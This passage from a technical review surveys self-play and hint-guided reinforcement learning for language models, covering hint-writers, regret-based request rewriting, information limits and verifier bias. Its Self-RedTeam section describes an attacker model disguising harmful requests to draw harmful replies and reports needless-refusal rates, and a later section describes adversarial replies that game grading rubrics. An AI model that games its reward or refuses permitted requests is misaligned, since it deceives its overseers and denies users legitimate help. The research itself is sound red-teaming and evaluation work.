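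Without the transfer term in the proposer's reward, HiLL did about as well as SAGE, whose hint-writer gets no reward for its hints. So most of HiLL's advantage over SAGE, 0.7 points on the Llama model and 1.9 on the Qwen model, comes from that term. Xia and colleagues tried three values of T on the Llama model, and all three beat the version without the term. But the tables don't include the spread over repeated runs, and 0.7 points could easily be noise.

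HiLL also had a stronger hint-writer. Its hint-writer started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which scored 65.8 on the same six benchmarks in Liao and colleagues' tests, far above either solver. The published ablations don't test a frozen hint-writer or one that doesn't see the failed attempt, so we can't tell from them how much training the hint-writer or showing it the attempt contributes.

### Hints from the solver itself

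SAGE, Liao and colleagues' system, needs no second model because the solver writes its own hints from the reference solution. It can do this even for a problem it can't solve. If all attempts fail, the solver tries again with a more detailed hint, up to a third level, and stops as soon as one attempt succeeds. It trains only on its attempts, so its hint-writing changes only as a side effect.

This beat GRPO by 2.0 points on the Llama model, 1.2 on Qwen2.5 and 1.3 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The hints matter less for stronger solvers. Under GRPO, Llama never got a right answer on 40.2% of the training problems during the run, and SAGE reduced this share to 30.0%. For Qwen3, the share under GRPO was only 1.3%.

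Liao and colleagues also tested whether the hints need to be updated as the solver trains. They trained Qwen3 on 4,500 problems that it had never solved in an earlier run. Hints that the current solver wrote worked better than those the model had written before training. Preparing ten different hints per problem in advance improved accuracy by 0.9 points, but accuracy was still 2.0 points lower than with the current solver's hints, so variety doesn't fully explain their advantage.

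Their theory gives one reason to expect this. Signal creation is greatest when the solver succeeds half the time, and a fixed hint that achieves that rate early in training will make the question too easy later. Fresh hints can be adjusted as the solver improves, even without a reward for adjusting them, although SAGE does so only roughly, through its choice of level.

On the Qwen2.5 model, SAGE used 2.3 times as much compute as GRPO and scored 1.2 points higher. A lighter version, which picks the level from the solver's accuracy in the previous pass through the data, used 1.2 times as much compute as GRPO and scored 0.8 points higher.

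### Hints from a stronger model

The year before HiLL, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, used a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to turn human-written solutions into conceptual hints, which they never updated. As in HiLL, the solver sees a hint only when all its unaided attempts fail.

The solver's update is different, because it aims directly at the question without the hint. For each token of a hinted answer, it uses the importance weight

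π_new(token | question) / π_old(token | question and hint).

A token that was likely only because of the hint gets a small weight, so the solver learns little from it. At the start of an update, when the old and new solvers are the same, hint reliance is the negative logarithm of the product of these weights across all tokens in the answer. HiLL therefore chooses hints using the same ratio that Nath and colleagues use to correct the solver's update.

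The denominator has to include the hint. When Nath and colleagues left it out, training became unstable. Liao and colleagues had a similar problem when they sampled answers with a hint but computed the update as if there were none, with accuracy falling from 59.2 to 56.5.

The hints raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 49.3% under GRPO to 51.0%. When the solver could write longer answers, the gain shrank to 0.3 points. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points, but more than half of that gain came from one benchmark with 30 problems.

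The timing of the hints mattered much more. When Nath and colleagues gave hints on every question, accuracy was 41.0%, not far above the untrained model's 38.4%. Accuracy was 50.5% when they gave hints whenever fewer than a quarter of the attempts succeeded, almost as good as when they waited for every attempt to fail.

They also prove that, for a small enough step, adding hinted attempts improves the solver more than GRPO alone if those attempts have a positive average advantage. The extra gain from each question is proportional to the solver's pass rate without the hint, so it is zero for a question the solver could never answer unaided. Hints help most with questions that are very hard but not impossible.

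### Does the hint-writer need training?

Fixed hints from GPT-4o beat GRPO in Nath and colleagues' main test, and SAGE beat GRPO without rewarding its hint-writer, so a gain doesn't require training the hint-writer. It's less clear whether that training adds enough to justify the extra computation.

Wang and colleagues reran HiLL on three other solvers, with three runs each. They compared it with QuestA, which shows the solver part of the reference solution and gradually shows less of it. They also tested their own system, HATCH, in which one model learns from both writing hints and solving problems. HATCH gives hinted attempts less weight as more questions produce a mix of right and wrong answers without hints. The table shows average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks.

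| Training | Llama 3.2, 1B | Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.4 | 36.4 | 47.6 |
| QuestA | 6.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| HiLL | 5.7 | 37.2 | 49.4 |
| HATCH | 7.1 | 40.0 | 53.8 |

Hints from HiLL's trained hint-writer worked about as well as fixed pieces of the solution. The largest difference was under 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs (standard deviations of up to 0.8).

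The best evidence that training the hint-writer helps comes from changing only the source of HATCH's hints. On the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 48.1% with hints the original model had written in advance and 48.8% with hints from a 30-billion-parameter model. It rose to 50.2% when the current solver wrote the hints without being trained to, and to 53.8% when it also learned from how well they worked. Training the hint-writer added 3.6 points, compared with 0.7 from using the larger model.

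HATCH uses the same model weights to write hints and solve problems, so some of the 3.6 points could come from what the solver learns by studying reference solutions rather than from better hints. How training weighted the hinted attempts also mattered more than training the hint writer. When Wang and colleagues kept that weight constant, HATCH fell to 45.0%, below plain GRPO, even though it was still learning to write hints.

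### Beyond the hinted problems

Other experiments suggest that the benefits of hints may not extend far beyond the training examples. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared GRPO with and without hints that gave pseudocode or named the key idea of an algorithm. The hints helped the solver learn its training examples faster. But among solvers that had learned these examples equally well, those trained with hints did about as well as those trained without them on close variants, and worse on more distant ones.

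Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on hard physics problems with hints about how to set them up. The hints changed the model's answers during training, but on 87 new problems the model scored only one percentage point higher than one trained without hints (95% interval −1 to 3). The test included only one hinted run of at most 60 updates, so it doesn't rule out the gains reported for HiLL and SAGE over 500 steps.

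### The need for reference solutions

HiLL, SAGE, HATCH, and Nath and colleagues' system all write their hints from a full reference solution, while SOAR and INFUSER need only the answers to their target problems. If solutions are available, using them to write hints seems to work better than training a model to imitate them. Nath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model reached 40.4% when trained to copy the human solutions and 51.0% when trained with hints. When Liao and colleagues trained their three solvers to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, all three performed worse than before training.

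The requirement limits these methods to problems that a person or a stronger model has already solved. Self-Guided Self-Play can work on a theorem with no known proof, because Lean can check any proof the solver finds, but HiLL's proposer would have no solution to draw its hint from.

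## eva and Self-RedTeam: open-ended requests and worst-case guarantees

Many requests to a language model, such as writing a cover letter or explaining a diagnosis, can be answered well in many different ways. They have no reference solution and no program can check the replies, so a training loop for them needs another model as a judge. The judge may be a reward model, which scores each reply, or a classifier, which labels it as harmful or harmless, for example. Two of the systems below come with a theorem about the solver's worst case, but both theorems describe an ideal end point that training may never reach.

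### eva: rewriting the most promising requests

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes eva, a loop built around Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter Google model. eva chooses requests by regret, the gap between the best attainable reward and the reward the solver currently gets. The best attainable reward is unknown for an open-ended request such as writing a cover letter, so eva estimates regret from the solver's replies.

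The solver first trains in the ordinary way on 10,000 requests from UltraFeedback, a mostly human-written collection. Each round of eva then works as follows:

1. The solver writes six replies to each request, and a fixed reward model scores them.
2. The system estimates each request's regret as the highest score minus the lowest. It then samples a quarter of the requests, favouring those with high estimates.
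3. A language model rewrites the sampled requests. Its instructions ask it to add a constraint, for example, or to demand more reasoning steps or move to a related topic.
4. The system builds a new training set, with 80% rewritten requests and 20% old ones.
5. The solver writes six replies to each request in the new set and trains on the best and the worst of them.

The last step typically uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, which learns from pairs of replies instead of rewards. For a better reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻, it minimizes

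−ln S(β · [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), π is the solver's probability for a reply, π₀ is a fixed reference model's probability, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the solver favours the better reply more strongly than the reference model does. A request with a large gap between its best and worst replies therefore also gives DPO a clear pair to learn from.

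Only the solver learns in this loop. The reward model stays fixed, and the rewriter follows fixed written instructions and receives no scores. As the solver changes, the loop chooses different requests to rewrite but keeps rewriting them in the same way. Ye and colleagues leave a trainable proposer to future work.

eva also has an online version, which rewrites requests after every small batch and estimates regret as the highest score minus the average. If rewards were only 0 or 1, this estimate would equal 1 − p when some but not all replies succeed and 0 otherwise, which is exactly Absolute Zero's reward for its proposer. The highest score minus the lowest would be 1 for any mixture of successes and failures, which is the flat reward in Self-Questioning Language Models. eva in effect extends these two rules to graded scores.

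### eva's results in 2024

The main test was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. A GPT-4 model compares each reply with one from an older GPT-4 model. Gemma's win rate was 41.3% before training. The table shows its win rate after one round of training on human-written requests, and after a second round on either eva's requests or new human-written ones. Each of the four rows uses a different method of training on preferences.

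| Method | First round | Second round, eva | Second round, new human requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

eva's requests worked at least as well as new human-written ones. In the online version, 10,000 human-written requests and their rewrites brought the win rate to 62.4%, about the same as the 62.7% from training on 60,000 human-written requests. This put a 9-billion-parameter model ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on the Arena-Hard leaderboard of the time, though newer models have long since overtaken both.

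Most of the gain didn't depend on regret. With DPO, rewriting randomly chosen requests raised the win rate from 51.6% to 57.5%, and choosing them by estimated regret added another 2.6 points. That added gain is uncertain, because a win rate near 60% on 500 requests has a standard error of about two points. Training on the high-regret requests without rewriting them gave 55.3%, and favouring low-regret requests gave 52.3%. Some of the gain may also have come from the rewriter's own knowledge, because the settings list Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro alongside Gemma for this step.

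Replies grew about 13% longer in the DPO run, which may explain part of the gain, since model judges tend to prefer longer replies. On AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a model as judge, eva raised the plain win rate from 51.7% to 55.5%, but the length-corrected win rate only from 55.0% to 55.4%. The online version raised the corrected rate more, from 54.2% to 61.0%. In the DPO run, scores on grade-school mathematics and MMLU-Pro changed by less than half a point, so the solver learned to write replies that judges preferred without improving at those subjects.

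### Regret on three requests

Suppose that a judge scores replies from 0 to 1 and the proposer can choose among three requests:

- Name next week's winning lottery numbers. Even an honest reply that nobody can know them gets 0.1, because it doesn't do what the user asked.
- Turn a short note into a polite email.
- Summarize a complicated lease for a new tenant.

The solver writes six replies to each. The lottery replies all score 0.1. The emails score 0.85, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, and the lease summaries score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7.

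| Request | Average score | Best attainable | 1 − average | True regret | eva's estimate (highest − lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (impossible) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Email (easy) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Lease (hard but learnable) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A proposer rewarded for low solver scores would keep choosing the lottery request, because the solver can never improve at it. If the proposer were rewarded for regret instead, it would choose the lease request. Once the solver averages 0.85 on lease summaries, their regret falls to 0.05, and the proposer has to find other requests to keep its reward high.

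eva's estimate matches the true regret for the lease only because of the numbers in this example. If all six summaries had scored 0.2, the estimate would be 0 and the true regret 0.7, so eva would never select the request. The judge can also mislead it in the other direction. If the judge gave the lottery replies random scores between 0 and 0.6, the estimated regret would be as high as 0.6, although there would still be nothing to learn.

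### The minimax-regret guarantee

The theory behind eva comes from Dennis and colleagues' maze experiments with a system called PAIRED, where regret was a second agent's score minus the solver's. The maze designer and the second agent try to maximize regret, and the solver tries to minimize it.

A minimax-regret solver keeps its largest regret over all tasks as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's solver does this if two conditions hold. The three players must be in a Nash equilibrium, so that none can gain by changing its strategy alone. The designer and the second agent must also be unable to gain by changing their strategies together.

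To see why, let v be the solver's regret at the equilibrium. The designer and the second agent can't raise it even by changing together, so v is the largest regret this solver has on any task. Suppose another solver's largest regret were below v. Switching to that solver would then bring the regret on the equilibrium's tasks below v, so the original solver could gain by changing alone, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

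The second condition matters because some equilibria are useless. Suppose the designer builds only sealed mazes and neither agent has learned to move. Neither agent gains by learning to move on its own, since a sealed maze can't be solved. The designer doesn't gain by opening a maze on its own, since neither agent could cross it. But the designer and the second agent would both gain if the designer opened a maze and the second agent learned to cross it, so the second condition rules this case out.

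A related theorem covers tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Suppose successes score between 0.8 and 1, failures score between 0 and 0.1, and some solver succeeds on every solvable task. That solver's regret is never more than 0.2. Failing a solvable task means a regret of at least 0.7, so a minimax-regret solver can't fail any of them. The general theorem requires only that the range of scores within each class be smaller than the gap between the classes.

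Maximizing the worst score doesn't have this property. In one of the paper's examples, the second of two tasks is impossible. One solver scores 0 on both tasks, and another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Judging by the worst score favours the first solver, even though it succeeds at neither task.

### What training delivers

Ye and colleagues apply the guarantee to eva in a weaker form. They state that at a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help either player, the solver's regret is the best possible in the worst case among nearby solvers. Three of the conditions for this are hard to meet:

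- **An equilibrium.** Chen and Li's growth theorem says something about every round of their loop, but this guarantee covers only the end point. eva runs for a few rounds, and nothing shows that it gets there. It also never looks for the request with the highest regret, because it samples requests and rewrites them without regard to their scores.
- **True regret.** eva compares the solver with its own best reply in a small sample. PAIRED's second agent can at least learn to solve tasks that the solver can't.
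- **A sound reward.** The theory treats the reward model as always right. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can produce requests unlike those the reward model learned to score, and that it may need further training as a result.

Even a true minimax-regret solver might do poorly on average, because the criterion compares solvers only by their largest regret. A solver with a regret of 0.3 on every request ranks equally with one that has a regret of 0.3 on a single request and 0 on the rest. eva's benchmarks measure average performance, so they don't test the worst-case guarantee.

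PAIRED did improve performance on difficult new mazes. Its solvers succeeded in 40% of trials in a hand-built labyrinth and 18% in another hard maze, compared with 10% and 0% for solvers trained with a designer that only minimized their score.

### Self-RedTeam: one model attacks and defends

Minimizing the solver's score fails in mazes because the designer can seal off the goal. This isn't a problem when every request has a good reply, as in safety training, where a model can always refuse a harmful request. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both the attacker (the proposer) and the defender (the solver).

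The attacker rewrites requests from a public dataset, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious. The defender replies to the rewritten request, and both players can reason privately before answering. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

The defender's main reward has two parts. The defender gains *a* if its reply is harmless and loses *a* if it is harmful. It also gains *b* for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses *b* for doing the opposite.

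| Request | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | a + b |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | a − b |
| Harmful | Harmful | −a − b |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | a + b |
| Harmless | Refusal | a − b |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −a + b |

The attacker's main reward is the negative of the defender's. The attacker also gets a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, and both players get a bonus for using the right format.

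The harmless requests stop the defender from refusing everything. If half the requests are harmless, refusing every request earns an average of a, while handling each one correctly earns a + b.

The best possible reward is a + b for every request in the table. The defender's regret is therefore a + b minus its reward, so an attacker that minimizes the defender's reward also maximizes its regret. In this game, a request can be impossible only if the classifier makes a mistake, such as labeling every possible reply to it as harmful.

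### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible request is safe. The theorem uses a simpler reward than the one in the table, with −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal, and 0 or more for any other safe reply.

At equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every request. If it gave an unsafe reply to some request, the attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender's reward to −1, so the defender's equilibrium reward couldn't be higher than −1. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by switching to that strategy, so the players wouldn't be at an equilibrium.

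This proof assumes a fixed reply to each request, but a language model usually samples its replies. With sampling, the argument shows only that the average reward for each request is at least 0. If a safe reply can earn 1, a defender could be unsafe half the time and still average 0. The guarantee is stronger for a request where no safe reply earns more than a refusal. Any chance of an unsafe reply would then bring the average below 0, so the theorem rules it out.

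In training, a harmful answer to a harmless request earns b − a, and refusing that request earns a − b. The argument also depends on refusals scoring higher than harmful answers, so it applies directly to these rewards only if a is greater than b.

The bonuses for format and for faithful rewriting also break the zero-sum structure. Liu and colleagues treat them as approximate limits on what the players may do. They also say that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge approves of the reply.

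### Measured safety and needless refusals

Liu and colleagues trained four models that had already received ordinary safety training. During the game, they also trained the models on ordinary conversations. The 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9% to 21.0% without these conversations, but was 38.1% with them.

The table shows how often each model gave a harmful reply to disguised harmful requests. It also shows how often each model complied with harmless requests disguised to look like attacks, and with the plain, harmless questions in XSTest, a test for needless refusals. Each cell gives the percentages before and after training.

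| Model | Harmful replies | Complied, disguised harmless | Complied, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 87.2 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 95.6 → 96.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 92.4 → 94.9 |

All four models became much safer without refusing many more harmless requests. But they still gave harmful replies to between a fifth and a half of the disguised harmful requests, which is far from the theorem's end point. An automated attack over several turns of conversation succeeded against the 14B model 66% of the time, down from 76%.

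Training only the defender, on a fixed set of requests, achieved much of the same improvement. When this training included the same practice on conversations, the 14B model gave harmful replies to 50.5% of the disguised requests, compared with 37.2% under Self-RedTeam. For Llama, the rates were 25.9% and 21.4%. These test requests come from the same dataset as the ones the attacker rewrote. On disguised attacks from HarmBench, a separate benchmark, the two methods were within about two percentage points of each other for all four models.

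The attacker benefited more clearly from a changing opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks relied on a single tactic. In Self-RedTeam, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The compliance tests revealed two cases of needless refusal that the harm scores alone would have hidden, and each case showed up on only one of the tests. In one version of the Llama run, without private reasoning or practice on conversations, the defender gave harmful replies to only 2.4% of the disguised harmful requests, but it also complied with only 52.8% of the disguised harmless ones. It still answered 98.5% of XSTest's questions. A model trained with another safety method, LLM-LAT, complied with 82.4% of the disguised harmless requests but only 0.4% of XSTest's questions.

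Several results suggest that the defender became safer rather than just learning to satisfy WildGuard. Attack success also fell when other judges scored the responses, and a 7B model trained with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, improved when WildGuard did the scoring.

### Recursive Reward Improvement: attacking the rubric first

An attacker can also test the reward before the solver trains on it. Dai, Liu and colleagues did this for medical tasks, such as writing a referral letter, in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (October 2026). The proposer writes the task and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with positive points for useful content and negative points for errors. A judge model decides which criteria a reply meets. The reply's score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total of all positive points in the rubric.

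A reply can mention everything in the rubric without being useful. To find rubrics that reward such replies, a model reads the rubric and writes an adversarial reply that meets as many criteria as possible while helping as little as possible. The same model also writes an honest reply without seeing the rubric. If the honest reply doesn't score at least 0.20 higher, the system tries to repair the task and its rubric, in up to two rounds. A new positive criterion must be one that only the honest reply meets, and a new negative criterion must be one that only the adversarial reply meets.

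One task in the paper concerns an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who has had several falls. The doctor must weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding, using a stroke score that gives two points for being 75 or older. Suppose the rubric gives 8 points for mentioning the stroke score, 6 for mentioning the falls and 6 for mentioning the dose of the drug (these points are made up). The adversary's reply mentions all three but gives the patient only one point for age, and scores 20/20 = 1. The honest reply leaves out the dose and scores 14/20 = 0.7.

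The repair adds 5 points for counting age correctly and subtracts 10 for counting it wrongly. The adversary's reply now scores (20 − 10)/25 = 0.4 and the honest one (14 + 5)/25 = 0.76, so the rubric passes.

The solver, the only component whose weights change, then trains on the tasks with GRPO. Another model reads the training results and the exploits found so far, then rewrites the proposer's instructions to avoid the same weaknesses.

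Dai and colleagues tested the solver on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. A 9-billion-parameter solver scored 42.4 out of 100 after training on tasks from a proposer with fixed instructions. Updating the instructions raised the score to 50.6, and adding the adversary raised it to 53.3. The adversary accounts for only 2.7 points of the total gain of 10.9. Each score comes from the end of a single training run. Almost all of the total gain came from writing tasks, where the score rose from 19.9 to 59.0. Scores on consultation and research tasks each rose by half a point.

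A stronger teacher wasn't necessary, since the gain over fixed instructions was 10.3 points when the frozen 9B model played every role except the solver. A 27B solver trained only on medical tasks improved from 18.9 to 25.5 on expert-written finance and law tasks, but gained only 1.2 points on them when trained with fixed instructions.

The repaired rubrics were still easy to exploit. Repairs cut the adversary's average lead over the honest reply from 0.43 to 0.01, but chance may account for part of the drop because the system kept only the rewrites that reduced the lead in a new test. During training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases after the first repair. The system still trains on tasks with exploitable rubrics to keep the training set varied.

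Of 12,147 exploits, about a third contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalized, and another 29% took advantage of loose wording. In 14%, the rubric was wrong, outdated or too narrow, and correct replies lost points. Comparing two replies can't reliably catch such errors, because the model that writes the honest reply may make the same mistake.

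## When the loop can keep improving: results on information and checking

Most of the loops described so far, including some that checked every answer by running a program, stopped improving after a few rounds or a few hundred steps. Several groups have looked for general reasons, some by asking how much a solver can still learn from data the loop produces, and others by asking how reliable the check on that data has to be.

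### No new facts, but new abilities

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, start from a limit. Let X be something the model should learn, and suppose the loop uses no information about X beyond what its weights already contain. Then

I(W_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(W_t; X),

where W_t stands for the weights after round t and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the result of yesterday's election, for example, no amount of self-play will reveal it. Outside documents or reference answers can, because they break the assumption.

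The limit doesn't rule out progress in mathematics, because mutual information ignores how much computation an answer takes. The factors of 8,051 follow from the rules of arithmetic, so someone with unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about them. Both sides of the inequality are then zero, whether or not the model can find the factors. A proposer can pick 83 and 97, multiply them, and ask the solver to factor 8,051. This adds no outside facts, but the solver can still get better at factoring, because training makes it easier to reach an answer that its weights already determined.

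*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to a model's own judgment. A model can easily compute the probability it gives to a finished answer, but finding its most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no efficient method is known. Training the model on answers it rates highly makes it produce them directly, which the paper calls sharpening. This improves accuracy only if the answers the model rates highly tend to be right.

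### Learnable information for a limited learner

To measure how much a particular solver could learn from a set of data, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, borrow a definition from Finzi and colleagues. Consider every model P that fits within a limit on parameters and a limit on computation. The best one for the data X minimizes

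|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the length of the data's description once the model is known. For the best model, the first term is the data's learnable information, also called epiplexity, and the second is the information that still looks random.

A string of 10,000 sevens has almost no learnable information, because a tiny model predicts all of it. A string of 10,000 random digits also has almost none, because no model can help predict it, and about 33,000 bits of randomness remain. A collection of solved algebra problems has more, because a model that captures the rules of algebra is longer but makes every solution easier to predict. The amount also depends on the learner. Text encrypted with a short key has a simple description, but it looks random to a learner that can't find the key.

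Nobody can search through every possible model, so Liu and colleagues train one and add up how much its predictions improve. If 1,000 tokens take an average of 2.0 bits each to encode when the model first sees them and 1.2 bits each after training, the estimate is 800 bits.

### Three requirements, argued but not proved

Liu and colleagues conclude that a loop needs three things to keep improving. First, proposing and checking must be easier than solving, and the proposer and verifier must improve along with the solver. Second, the solver's capacity must grow, through more parameters or longer reasoning. Third, the proposer must look for outside material that suits the solver's current weaknesses.

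One result supporting the first requirement is a theorem from Finzi and colleagues about one-way permutations. These functions rearrange the set of n-bit strings and are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. For a learner with limited computation, predicting the input from the output is harder than predicting the output from the input, by at least c·log n bits for some constant c. With unlimited computation, there would be no difference. The theorem shows that reversing a question can change its difficulty without adding any facts. But it assumes that one-way permutations exist, which nobody has proved, and no efficient solver could learn to reverse one, so the theorem doesn't help to find useful questions.

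The argument for more capacity rests on a simpler fact, that a wider choice of models can't make the shortest total description longer. It can make the learnable part shorter, though, as happened in an experiment with Absolute Zero's tasks, where the estimated learnable information first rose and then fell as the solver got larger. Liu and colleagues think the largest solvers memorized the data instead of learning its structure. In the same experiment, stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks had far more of it than deduction or abduction tasks.

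A second experiment tracked the data over several rounds of self-play. Learnable information fluctuated instead of rising, and the solver got worse. This fits their diagnosis, but they didn't test whether a loop that met all three requirements would avoid the problem. They also caution that the measure is new and counts structure that may be useless for the task.

### Measuring what each round adds

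Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a running measurement. After each round, they train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on that round's questions and answers. They then compare how well it predicts the next round's text:

C_t = average cost per token of the new round − average cost per token of the previous round.

The cost of a token is its negative log-probability under the small model. If that model fits the previous round perfectly, C_t equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and previous rounds plus the change in entropy, a measure of variety.

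Suppose each question is a single token, either "algebra" or "geometry". If the share of algebra goes from 90% to 50%, the divergence is 0.74 bits and the entropy rises by 0.53 bits, so C_t is 1.27 bits. If it goes from 50% to 90%, the divergence is 0.53 bits and the entropy falls by the same amount, so C_t is exactly zero. A value of zero can therefore mean either that the questions have stopped changing or that they are getting narrower, and either is a good reason for an alarm.

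Wang and colleagues prove that C_t can't rise from one round to the next if neither the divergence nor the entropy change rises. C_t is the sum of these two terms, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, and the useful evidence comes from experiments.

They ran six methods, including R-Zero and Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds each on a 4-billion-parameter model. All six improved, levelled off and then declined. In every run, C_t fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The table compares ways of choosing when to stop, with results averaged over the six methods.

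| Stopping rule | Accuracy on MATH | Average round chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to round 15 | 39.01 | 15.0 |
| Stop after two rounds with low C_t | 46.32 | 6.3 |
| Stop when accuracy on held-out questions stops rising | 47.01 | 7.7 |
| Best round in hindsight | 47.15 | 7.7 |

C_t forecast decline, but testing the solver on held-out questions worked slightly better. Unlike that test, C_t needs no questions with known answers. Every run eventually declined, so the experiment can't show how often the alarm would stop a loop that would have kept improving.

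The alarm can also come too late. When Wang and colleagues switched a run from mathematics to programming, the alarm came two rounds after the peak. After they retrained the small model on the first round of programming data, the alarm came one round before the peak.

They also used the small model to give unfamiliar examples more weight in training. Stopping early raised the average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 50.18 to 52.49, and the weighting raised it to 53.55. But unfamiliar text isn't necessarily useful, since a sudden burst of nonsense would also raise C_t. To account for this, Wang and colleagues also favour examples that resemble the solver's mistakes when they select outside data.

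### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a solver is right 40% of the time, and its verifier accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts the 40 right ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, so 40/52, or 77%, of the accepted answers are right. If the solver learns to imitate the accepted answers exactly, its accuracy rises to 77%.

Further improvement depends on whether the verifier's mistakes are random. If it accepts one in five wrong answers at random, accuracy rises to 94% in the next round and 99% in the round after. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, accuracy stays at 77%, because the solver now gives only answers that the verifier accepts.

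Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a limit of the second sort for linear regression. The model must learn the unknown coefficients θ* in y = x·θ* + noise. It first fits some real data, then repeatedly generates data from its own estimate, keeps what a verifier accepts, and refits. The verifier has a fixed estimate of its own, θ_c, and accepts a point if

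|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r|x| + σ_c.

The constant σ_c allows for noise, and r allows for error in the verifier's estimate. The proof assumes that θ* lies within distance r of θ_c. It also assumes that the generated inputs point in fixed, perpendicular directions, with the same number of accepted points in each direction.

Under these assumptions, filtering can improve the estimate at first because it removes some of the random error. But in the long run the estimate converges to θ_c, so the model acquires the verifier's bias. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

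For a one-dimensional example, let x = 1, the true value be 2.0 and the verifier's estimate be 2.2. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts values within 1.3 of its estimate (r = 0.5 and σ_c = 0.8). With so many samples that chance plays no part, a model that starts at 1.4 develops as follows:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.40 | 1.86 | 2.05 | 2.13 | 2.17 | 2.20 |
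| Error | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The model gets much better for two rounds and then worse, although the verifier never changes. It still ends up better than it began, because its first estimate was worse than the verifier's. If it had started at 2.05, the loop would have made it worse.

A good verifier can help a lot. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. Its digits then looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, they degraded badly.

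In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unchecked solutions did worse than the model that had generated them. Selecting solutions with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The verifier had to score about 0.6, on a scale from 0.5 for random selection to 1 for perfect selection, before the new model beat the generator.

A model gains less from checking its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the generation–verification gap as the improvement in average quality from giving more weight to answers that the verifier prefers. In the 40% example the gap is 37 percentage points, but for a solver that is already right 99% of the time it can't exceed one point. The gap can also be negative. In a run on grade-school mathematics reported in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier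 Gap* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model chose among its own answers, and after eight passes through the data the chosen answers were less accurate than its ordinary ones. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) cites other evidence that models often aren't reliably better at judging their answers than at writing them.

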